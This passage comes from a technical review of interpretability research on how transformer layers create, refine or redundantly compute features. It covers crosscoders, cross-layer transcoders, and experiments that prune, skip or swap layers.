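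Feature directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but most still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. One feature kept nearly the same direction for as long as it was strong, while another persisted through the whole model even though its direction changed rapidly. The residual connection alone would leave a direction unchanged, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that layers do more than pass these features along.

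### Features before and after an MLP

A second experiment addressed refinement and creation more directly, by comparing the stream $s$ that enters an MLP with the output $m$ that the MLP adds to it. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on both, but masked the encoder so that it could read only $s$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}s+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat s = W_{pre}f+b_{pre},\qquad \hat m = W_{post}f+b_{post}$$

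An ordinary transcoder reconstructs only $m$, so it can't tell whether a feature in the MLP's output was already in the stream. Here, the two decoders make that comparison possible. For feature $i$, the share of its decoder length that lies in the MLP output is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert W_{post,i}\rVert}{\lVert W_{pre,i}\rVert+\lVert W_{post,i}\rVert}$$

The features fell into three clear clusters.

| Share in the MLP output | Cluster | What the MLP does |
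|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Present only before | Writes nothing for the feature, which the residual connection carries onwards |
| Intermediate | Shared | Strengthens, weakens or redirects a feature already in the stream |
| Near 1 | Newly computed | Writes a feature that the decoder for the incoming stream does not use |

The comparison is with the MLP's output alone. Features in the top row are still in the stream after that output is added, because the addition keeps everything in $s$.

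Because the encoder reads only $s$, the researchers could also trace what each newly computed feature was made from. The contribution of an earlier feature $j$ to a new feature $i$ is

$$f_j\,(w_{enc,i}\cdot w_{pre,j})$$

where $w_{enc,i}$ is what feature $i$ looks for and $w_{pre,j}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the incoming stream. New features often stood for more abstract concepts than their inputs. One was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest inputs was active on one particular word in particular contexts.

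This is a fairly simple kind of composition. A token is normally only one of these words, so adding the word features together gives the value of "one of these words". A weighted sum of the stream before the MLP could therefore have given this value, whereas a conjunction such as "$a$ and $b$" also requires a threshold. The MLP may have added a separate direction for the result and a threshold that removes interference. Later layers could use that direction without picking up everything else the word features carry.

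Because of the masking, every feature in this crosscoder is a weighted sum of the incoming stream with a threshold applied. "Newly computed" therefore describes what the MLP writes, even if the same information could have been extracted earlier. The exclusive-or of two features $a$ and $b$ needs two thresholds, so it would appear as two new features, "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$".

For shared features with a share between 0.3 and 0.7, Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions before and after the MLP. The similarity was positive on average, but low and highly variable. They suggest that many features pass through the MLP without any nonlinear change but come out along a different direction, which would explain drift. For example, suppose the stream holds a feature at length 1 and the MLP adds another copy of length 1 whose cosine with the first is 0.2. The feature's direction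 in the stream then turns by about 39 degrees, but the feature is active in the same cases as before, so this counts as refinement under the definitions used here.

The gaps between the clusters may come partly from training. The penalty pushes short decoder directions towards zero, so a feature that is weakly present in the incoming stream could look entirely new. Dumas and colleagues found similar spurious features in crosscoders that compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

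### When several layers build one feature

Superposition within a layer spreads a feature over many neurons in that layer, and cross-layer superposition spreads it over neurons in several layers. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layers 6 and 7 both read $a$ and $b$ and both write along $u_c$, they work almost like two halves of one wider MLP. This might well happen when a model has more layers than its computation has steps.

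Suppose layer 6 writes $c$ at strength 0.6 and layer 7 raises it to 1. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- Layer 7 reads $a$ and $b$ and computes the remaining 0.4 independently.
- Layer 7 reads $c$ itself and adds two-thirds of its current value.

Both cases produce the same stream, and a crosscoder would give $c$ the same decoder lengths in each. An experimenter can tell them apart by removing $c$ between the two layers. Layer 7 then still writes 0.4 in the first case but nothing in the second.

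In the first case, it is hard to say whether layer 7 refines the feature or creates it. The feature was already in the stream, so by the definition used here layer 7 refines it. But layer 6 counts as having created the feature, and layer 7 does the same computation on the same inputs. The two layers can also do different parts of the computation. Layer 6 might respond to "$a$ and $b$" but also, wrongly, to "$a$ and $d$", with layer 7 cancelling the mistakes. Neither layer alone would then compute $c$ properly, so it makes sense to describe the two together. Lindsey and colleagues treat the gradual build-up of features as consistent with cross-layer superposition but not as proof of it, since one layer could produce a feature and the next amplify it.

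### How many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

The 2024 findings about lifespan rest on decoder lengths. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that decoder lengths give a misleading picture. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models and computed two measures. Norm coherence uses the decoder lengths:

$$c^{norm}_i=\frac{\sum_l \lVert W^l_{dec,i}\rVert}{\max_l \lVert W^l_{dec,i}\rVert}$$

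It is 1 if all the length is at one layer and 8 if all eight lengths are equal. Functional coherence has the same form, but uses the average relative change $S_{i,l}$ in the feature's activation when the experimenter sets layer $l$ to zero in the crosscoder's input:

$$c^{func}_i=\frac{\sum_l S_{i,l}}{\max_l S_{i,l}},\qquad S_{i,l}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i-f_i^{(\text{without }l)}}{f_i+\epsilon}\right|\right]$$

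The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If removing one layer reduces the activation by 90% and removing any one of the other seven reduces it by 13%, functional coherence is about 2.

On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence about 2, so a typical feature helped reconstruct all eight layers but drew most of its activation from only one or two. Demou and colleagues consider this a failure of the crosscoder. Its encoder has a separate matrix for each layer, and nothing makes a feature's weights correspond across layers. The loss also doesn't penalise a feature for relying on a single layer.

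We would also expect low functional coherence if a feature did persist across layers. If the same information is available at all eight layers, the encoder can read it from whichever layer has it most clearly and ignore the rest. Functional coherence measures how the crosscoder detects a feature, and gives little information about how many layers of the model contain it.

The proposed repair, called an fmxcoder, has two parts. One ties the layers together by building every encoder weight from three small matrices, and it treats the decoder in the same way:

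$$E_{j,i,l}=\mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\,G^{(2)}_i\,G^{(3)}_l\big)$$

Here $j$ is a coordinate of the stream, $i$ is a feature, $l$ is a layer, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal of the product. Changing a layer's matrix affects every feature, and changing a feature's matrix affects its weights at every layer. Training also masks each layer's activations from the encoder with probability 0.05, but the decoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer missing, so a feature that relies on a single layer does worse.

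| Dictionary for Pythia-410M | Functional coherence | Average score on six classification tasks (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | none | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | about 2 | 47.4 |
| Shared factors only | about 2 | 74.3 |
| Shared factors and masking | about 4 | 68.1 |

The features with the highest functional coherence tended to represent concepts. A feature for US states and cities in Gemma 2 2B scored 6.9 out of 8, while a digit detector scored 1.0 even though its norm coherence was 5.8. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 1,324 features in the repaired Pythia-410M dictionary had a shared meaning, compared with 128 in the standard one. Across the four models, the repair reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%.

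The table suggests, though, that functional coherence isn't what makes the dictionary better. Sharing the factors raised the classification score by 27 points without changing coherence. Masking then doubled coherence but lowered the score by 6 points, and the other three models showed the same pattern of scores. Masking also trains the dictionary to be coherent, so the higher coherence can't be evidence that the model spreads its features over four layers. A similar caution applies to *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, in which Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features at each layer to predict those at the next. They get closer correspondence between layers, but acknowledge that their measures of it partly overlap with the training objective.

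Some of the 2024 conclusions need more revision than others. The claim that many features span most of the model is weaker, because a long decoder vector at a distant layer may mean only that something there tends to occur with the feature. Some of the apparent drift could have the same cause, since the vectors being compared would then represent the feature at one layer and something that occurs with it at another. The finding that layers contain a lot of redundant information still holds, and it helps to explain why one or two layers are enough to detect a feature. The MLP experiment isn't directly affected either, because its encoder reads from only one place by design.

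The two crosscoders also treat decoder length differently, which probably matters. Anthropic's penalty increases with decoder length at every layer, which discourages long directions where they contribute little. Demou and colleagues instead limit the number of active features and minimise only the reconstruction error, so they don't penalise length. Their norm coherence of more than 7 may therefore be higher than Anthropic's dictionary would give. Consistent with this, many of Anthropic's features had clear peaks.

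An earlier result is also in tension with the idea that features effectively read from one or two layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried a "weakly causal" crosscoder, whose features read from a single layer and reconstruct that layer and later ones. For a given dictionary size, it did worse than the standard version by a factor of three to four. Reading from several layers may therefore be more useful than the functional coherence figure suggests. But weakly causal features also can't reconstruct layers before the one they read from, which could explain much of the gap.

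### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes what the stream contains, without modelling how the layers compute it. A cross-layer transcoder does model this. It replaces the MLPs with sparse features, each of which reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With $s_l$ for the stream entering the MLP of layer $l$ and $\hat m_l$ for the reconstructed output,

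$$z_l=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{enc}s_l),\qquad \hat m_l=\sum_{k\le l}W^{k\to l}_{dec}\,z_k$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term $k=l$. The motive for adding the others is to avoid long chains of near-duplicates, in which a feature at one layer activates a similar feature at the next.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly all the way to the end, and most fell in between. A feature's decoders measure how well it predicts the outputs of later MLPs, not how long the feature itself keeps acting. In the real model, a feature from layer 3 can't write directly to the output of the MLP at layer 10. That MLP has to read from the residual stream and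 compute its own output, which may amplify the old feature or may be a new feature that usually follows from it.

A prompt about capitals illustrates the difference. Given the pair Zagreb and Croatia, then Copenhagen, the model should answer Denmark. Per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features at layer 1. Much of such a chain may only maintain the signal as the residual stream grows, and merging it makes the computation easier to follow. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version hid this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their tool's causal structure differs from the model's, and that the tool is unfaithful in this case to the extent that the model really has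 the interaction.

They also tested the agreement by making the same small changes in the model and in its replacement, with attention patterns held fixed. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The replacement also leaves part of the MLP outputs unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that its open-source cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B account for 70–80% of the variance, similar to earlier ones.

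### Steps that the transcoder leaves out

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model small enough for the right answer to be known. It computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$", with inputs of 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

$$\begin{aligned} e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

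One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons output 1, and $i$ is 1. The second step depends on the first because it combines the outputs of $e$ to $h$. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps. But the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed all 16 possible cases perfectly with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of its features each recognised one combination of inputs that makes the answer true and wrote the final result directly. A researcher who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the second layer computed nothing.

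The penalty encourages this shortcut because it is based on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Letting an active feature write to more layers therefore adds much less to the penalty than activating separate features there. Lange and colleagues propose measuring the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and adding these up, as the original crosscoder does. However, a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

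When both kinds of transcoder were trained on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the attribution for the model's top prediction went to features in layers 0 and 1 with the cross-layer version, but was spread fairly evenly across layers with the per-layer version. The two Gemma transcoders came from different sources, so differences in their training may explain part of that contrast.

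Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can explain the same prediction differently. In the text of the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell" after a list of verbs. The per-layer transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, so there the prediction looked like pure memorisation. They concede that nobody knows the true mechanism, and that the per-layer features could be the spurious ones. Per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, uses a one-layer model of the absolute value function to show that a transcoder can match an output through a different mechanism.

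Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between the two layers to distinguish a chain of steps from cross-layer superposition. If both layers build the feature in parallel, the behaviour should survive. They also suggest checking whether the two layers write in different directions, since an intermediate result would normally have its own direction. Drift makes the second check unreliable, because an MLP can relay an old feature in a new direction. Cutting the connection is a better test, but it would also disrupt plain amplification. If the behaviour fails after the cut, this shows that the layers work in series, but not that the later one created a new feature.

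The same problem affects counts of features per layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely across layers. Most of layers 10–22 had 12 to 14 active features each, while the last layer averaged 0.9. The transcoder partly rebuilt the late layers' outputs from earlier features, but each of the last nine layers had a larger error than in a version with ten active features at every layer. Late MLP outputs are thus partly predictable from earlier features, and a low count doesn't show how much new computation they contain.

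### Transcoder features and the model's own neurons

Because a transcoder may learn a mechanism the model doesn't use, it helps to know which of its features correspond to something in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for "neuron features", which each match a single neuron. A feature qualified if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's input and output weights, respectively. In 13 openly available per-layer transcoders, neuron features were rare in early layers but accounted for around half of all feature activations in late ones. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the late-layer share ranged from 57.9% to 82.8%.

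Neuron features also matched the MLP better than the transcoder's other features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how the output of each responds to small changes in its input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means identical. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with all the other features together. When they retrained the transcoder from a different random seed, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features. Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million recurred, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

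This suggests that transcoders describe what individual late layers write more reliably than what early ones write. The remaining features may still capture real concepts. In one test, the top example for a transcoder feature contained the target two-word phrase for 75.6% of phrases, while almost none did for single neurons. But the low Jacobian similarity makes it doubtful that the MLP computes those features as separate units.

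In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models). Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the long-range connections don't follow the model's computation. However, cross-layer superposition would produce the same pattern, since a feature built jointly by neurons in several layers shouldn't match any one of them. Cutting the connections between those layers would help tell the two explanations apart, because a jointly built feature should largely survive the cut, while a step that the transcoder had skipped should not.

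## Skipping, swapping and removing layers

Researchers can also test a layer without a dictionary, by removing it from the model and seeing what goes wrong. To delete layer $l$, they set $h_{l+1} = h_l$, so the next layer receives the stream without layer $l$'s contribution. They can instead swap two layers, or replace one layer's weights with a copy of another's. Pruning means permanently deleting layers to make a model smaller, often with some training afterwards.

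Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs what that layer adds, while swapping two layers tests whether one relies on the other. In the earlier worked example, layer 6 created the feature $c$ and layer 8 strengthened it. Swapping layers 6 and 7 would change nothing, because layer 7 has no part in computing $c$. If layers 6 and 8 were swapped, layer 8 would run before $c$ existed, and $c$ would end up at strength 1 instead of 1.5. The refinement and ensemble accounts both predict that swapping neighbouring layers does little harm. But these swaps would also do little harm in a model that composes features, wherever the layer that uses a feature comes at least two layers after the one that created it.

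### Removing half of a model

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream entering the layer and the stream leaving it. Deleting the layers with the lowest scores worked better than more complicated pruning methods. They concluded that layers are highly redundant.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted whole blocks of consecutive layers. They looked for the block of $n$ layers that turned the stream least, using the angular distance at the last token of a text:

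$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}$$

After deleting the block, they "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on a fairly small amount of web text. Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to chance. This happened once they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Deleting the deepest layers instead, except the last, worked nearly as well after healing.

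In mathematics, by contrast, removing any layers lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Gromov and colleagues therefore suggest that shallow layers store and retrieve knowledge, while deeper ones matter for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning. Healing makes the MMLU result harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may teach the remaining layers to do some of what the removed layers did.

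Both scores also tend to pick late layers because the stream has grown longer by then, which has little to do with what those layers compute. If a layer writes a new feature of length 1, perpendicular to the stream, the feature turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 20 by only 3 degrees. Normalization shrinks the feature along with the rest of the stream, but a later layer can compensate with larger reading weights. A layer can therefore create a useful feature and still look like a good candidate for deletion.

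*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), which compares layers to painters passing a canvas along, is one of several studies that skipped layers, changed their order or ran them in parallel. According to a summary of this work by Csordás and colleagues, models tolerate such changes remarkably well on most tasks, but every study found mathematics to be an exception.

### Where pruned models fail

How redundant a layer looks depends heavily on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two of these only compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and removing layers other than the earliest had little effect on those scores. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also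 caused substantial damage.

On GSM8K, removing any one of several layers from Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, lowered accuracy considerably, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, counting from 0, so no later layer could have used its output. It must have contributed through the tokens the model generated, which then became part of the input. A layer can therefore be essential to a long calculation without producing anything for a later layer to build on.

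Removing layers harms longer reasoning even more. Earlier work had reported that ShortGPT kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20–30% of its layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, note that these evaluations relied mainly on tests like MMLU. When they applied ShortGPT to Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score declined gradually, but the score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was near zero once 10% of the layers were removed. With two or three layers removed, allowing more reasoning tokens no longer helped much. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples improved the pruned models but did not restore their original performance. Some got stuck in loops, including one that kept repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17.

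This sensitivity could come from the length of the answers rather than from the role of the missing layers. If deleting a layer adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, one-token answers are barely affected, but only about 14% of 2,000-token answers avoid such a mistake. The result would be the same whether the missing layer composed features or merely sharpened predictions.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, avoided the problem by looking only at the first token of the answer. They asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could still lower accuracy substantially across 200 problems, so some of these layers must contribute to the arithmetic itself. In longer solutions, a pruned model could set up a problem correctly and then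 get the arithmetic wrong. For example, one correctly worked out that Gary had 32 chickens that each laid 6 eggs a day, but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

Retraining recovered only part of the loss. When Shrestha and colleagues removed more layers from Llama, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They fine-tuned all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to the training problems, and accuracy rose to 51.5%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half the layers, still did badly at simple arithmetic after about 94 billion tokens of further training, although it differs from the other pruned models in too many ways to compare them directly.

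These results are evidence against the idea that all middle and late layers are interchangeable. They don't establish that the sensitive layers create features, since a layer that brings an existing digit feature to the right strength could be just as hard to replace. A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), Wen, Sun and colleagues removed individual weights rather than layers and found that the first token of the right answer had often only dropped from first place to third or fourth. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues showing that the list of apparently redundant layers can change with the objective used to choose them.

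### Swapping neighbours, and four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without retraining. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or moved, which ruined the predictions in every model. Some models were also very sensitive to changes at the end of the network. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

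Layers may tolerate swapping because they do the same job, or because they do different jobs that don't depend on each other. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing swaps with replacements. It measured the divergence between the model's predictions before and after each change. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave a divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs, so most neighbours could stand in for each other. In Qwen3-8B, the average divergence from these replacements was 1.13. Swaps were no more disruptive than replacements in any model, as expected, because a swap keeps both layers and a replacement loses one.

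In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the replacement test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests worked equally well. Two layers that can be swapped but can't replace each other probably do separate work in parallel, rather than performing successive steps or estimating the same thing.

Lad and colleagues combined their results with earlier findings about attention, probes and individual neurons to propose that inference has four stages.

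| Stage | Proposed role | Signs of it | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins the tokens of a word or name into one entity | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion | Creation |
| Feature engineering (up to about the midpoint) | Builds features that depend on context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction | Creation, with some refinement |
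| Prediction ensembling (from about the midpoint) | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Many neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens | Ensemble and prediction refinement |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes outdated features and unlikely candidates | Many neurons that lower scores; larger MLP outputs | Prediction refinement |

By this account, composition happens in roughly the first half of the model and refinement in the second. As evidence for the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. For the third stage, they used the activations of 32 late neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single one, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction.

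To test sharpening, researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident, and repeats at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Repeating a layer that nudges the prediction in a consistent direction would have this effect, but repeating a layer that computes a conjunction might too, because the second run could write the same feature again and double its strength.

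The boundaries between stages are approximate, and Lad and colleagues allow that one layer may take part in several. The signs of each stage are also averages over tokens, so individual tokens may not follow the same pattern. But if the account is even roughly right, a model's tolerance to losing a layer is poor evidence that the layer refines existing features, because feature engineering extends into the middle of the model, where deleting a layer does little harm.

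### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues examined how each layer affects all the later ones, because the damage to the output doesn't show which computations depended on a missing layer. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and only ten random GSM8K problems.

They began with each layer's relative contribution, the length of what it adds divided by the length of the stream:

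$$\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

The length of the additions relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected simply because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a perpendicular vector of length 1, the next addition would be 22% as long as the stream after 20 layers, 16% after 40 and 11% after 79. That decline is gradual, so the sudden drop needs another explanation.

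Csordás and colleagues next measured the cosine between each layer's addition and the stream. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly turned positive. They interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them. That interpretation is subject to the two caveats described earlier, superposition and layers that do several things at once. The second can matter a lot. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 along the stream and a new feature of length 1 perpendicular to it, the cosine is 0.71, which looks like plain strengthening.

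The third experiment was an intervention. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again while skipping layer $s$, and compared what every later layer $l$ added. If $\delta_l$ is the layer's normal addition and $\bar\delta_l$ its addition after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_l-\bar\delta_l\rVert}{\lVert \delta_l\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers and measured how much the later layers changed. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, in case a late layer matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's current prediction. The researchers conclude that late layers do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

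To test whether later tokens reuse a layer's computation, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a random position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had hardly any influence on later tokens, except for a few near the top. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where this influence fell, the cosine changed and the layers' contributions dropped.

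The measurements are more convincing together than alone, but they come from the same few problems. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved like the 70B model, and instruction tuning made little difference, but the effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers seemed to accumulate information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens, until a layer around the 40th gathered most of it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 and found underused depth across model sizes, kinds of training and tasks, but acknowledges that its measures are somewhat unstable.

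A similar pattern appears in protein models, which treat amino acids as tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families, using 40 protein sequences for the main tests. Many of the models fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so they have no "future" tokens. For those models, the researchers hid 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

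Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the rest of the computation, and in several model families this pattern was clearer in larger models. ESM3 was an exception, because skipping its earliest layers had the least effect. ProGen3 followed the general pattern, but model size made no clear difference. Next-token prediction can't be the whole cause, since models with other training objectives show the same pattern. All the models must output token probabilities, which may be why their last layers behave alike.

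### New features that no later layer reads

The skipping experiments are good evidence that late layers in these Llama models rarely build on one another. But as explained earlier, a late layer can compute a new feature that only the output uses, so the experiments don't show that late layers only adjust existing features. Skipping such a layer would change the current prediction but barely affect later layers, which is what Csordás and colleagues observed.

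Forty late layers could even do this in parallel, each combining different features from the first half of the model. Together they would act like one very wide layer, so half the model's depth would add only one step of composition.

A layer's position also limits its influence, since the last layer can't affect any other layer and the one before it can affect only one. This makes weak effects near the end less informative, but it can't explain a sharp change at the midpoint, where 40 layers remain. The prompts were also fixed, so the experiment left out the main way a late layer can influence future tokens in ordinary use, which is by changing the next word the model writes. That may be how the last layer of Qwen3-8B can matter so much on GSM8K.

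A later layer may also depend on an earlier one even when skipping the earlier one has only a weak effect. If the later layer's addition is the sum of 100 equally strong, perpendicular features, and skipping the earlier layer removes one of them, the relative change is only 0.1, even if that feature depended completely on the skipped layer. Taking the largest value over tokens doesn't help, because the other 99 features are active on the same token. Rare combinations of features may also never appear in ten school mathematics problems.

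Averages can miss some of the direct effects between layers. Csordás and colleagues measured these effects by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread any further. They found scattered pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer builds on the earlier one. Some of these pairs have a pattern across tokens that resembles induction heads.

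The protein results are another reason not to assume that layers with weak influence are refining the output. In every model that was not trained to predict the next token, Siji and colleagues found weak effects in a group of early layers as well as in a group of late ones. They suggest that the early layers may develop features that other positions use only much later.

### Similar streams and redundant layers

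A low effective depth can also make layers look idle when they aren't. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, averaged the stream at each layer over every text passage in a large sample, and computed the similarity $S_{ij}$ between layers $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. One can write their measure for a model of $L$ layers as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}}$$

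The result is 1 if all layers hold identical representations and $L$ if the representations have nothing in common. For a 32-layer Llama model it is about 1.5, which seems to imply that most layers do nothing.

But the stream at layer 32 still contains everything that layer 16 wrote. If all the additions are unrelated and equally large, layer 16 has half of what layer 32 has, so their similarity is 16/32. In general, for $i<j$, the similarity is $i/j$, and adding up all the pairs gives

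$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This value is always below 2, even though the calculation assumes that every layer writes something entirely new. For a model with 80 layers, it would be 1.98. Models with random weights had values in the same low range as trained models, so most of the effect comes from the residual connection.

Fifteen of the sixteen language models tested scored below the level expected if the layers' additions were unrelated, typically by 20–44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute this mainly to similarity between the additions, which refinement or an ensemble would produce. But their measure compares how activations vary across texts and ignores rotation, so it can't detect when a layer writes an old pattern in a new direction. They warn against treating a low score as evidence that layers are unused, or using it to choose which layers to prune.

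Redundancy is compatible with either account of depth. Lad and colleagues suggest that models still work after a layer is deleted partly because several paths contribute to the same output, and some later layers may repair errors left by earlier ones. Suppose that layers 40 and 41 can each compute "$a$ and $b$", and that layer 41 writes the feature only when it is missing from the stream. Deleting layer 40 then does no harm because layer 41 writes the feature instead, and deleting layer 41 does no harm because layer 40 has already written it. Testing one layer at a time would therefore make both seem unnecessary, although deleting them together would remove a feature that the model needs.

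## Measuring what layers compute only in combination

Skipping a layer removes its output and also changes what every later layer does. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, JaeSeong Kim and KyungTae Lim separate these two effects by running every combination of layers in a short stretch of a model. They wanted to know whether trained layers act on each other's results, or make corrections that would be much the same if each layer ran alone.

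### The joint part

Let $g_i(h)$ be everything that layer $i$ adds to a stream $h$. Run after layer 1, layer 2 adds $g_2(h+g_1(h))$. Without layer 1, it would add $g_2(h)$. The joint part of the two layers is the difference:

$$U_{\{1,2\}}(h) = g_2(h+g_1(h)) - g_2(h)$$

Suppose the residual stream is a single number $h$ that starts at 0.5. Layer 1 adds 1, and layer 2 adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$. Without layer 1, layer 2 adds nothing. After layer 1, its input is 1.5, so it adds 0.5. The joint part is the difference, 0.5. If layer 2 instead added 0.3 whatever its input, the joint part would be 0, although both layers would still change the stream.

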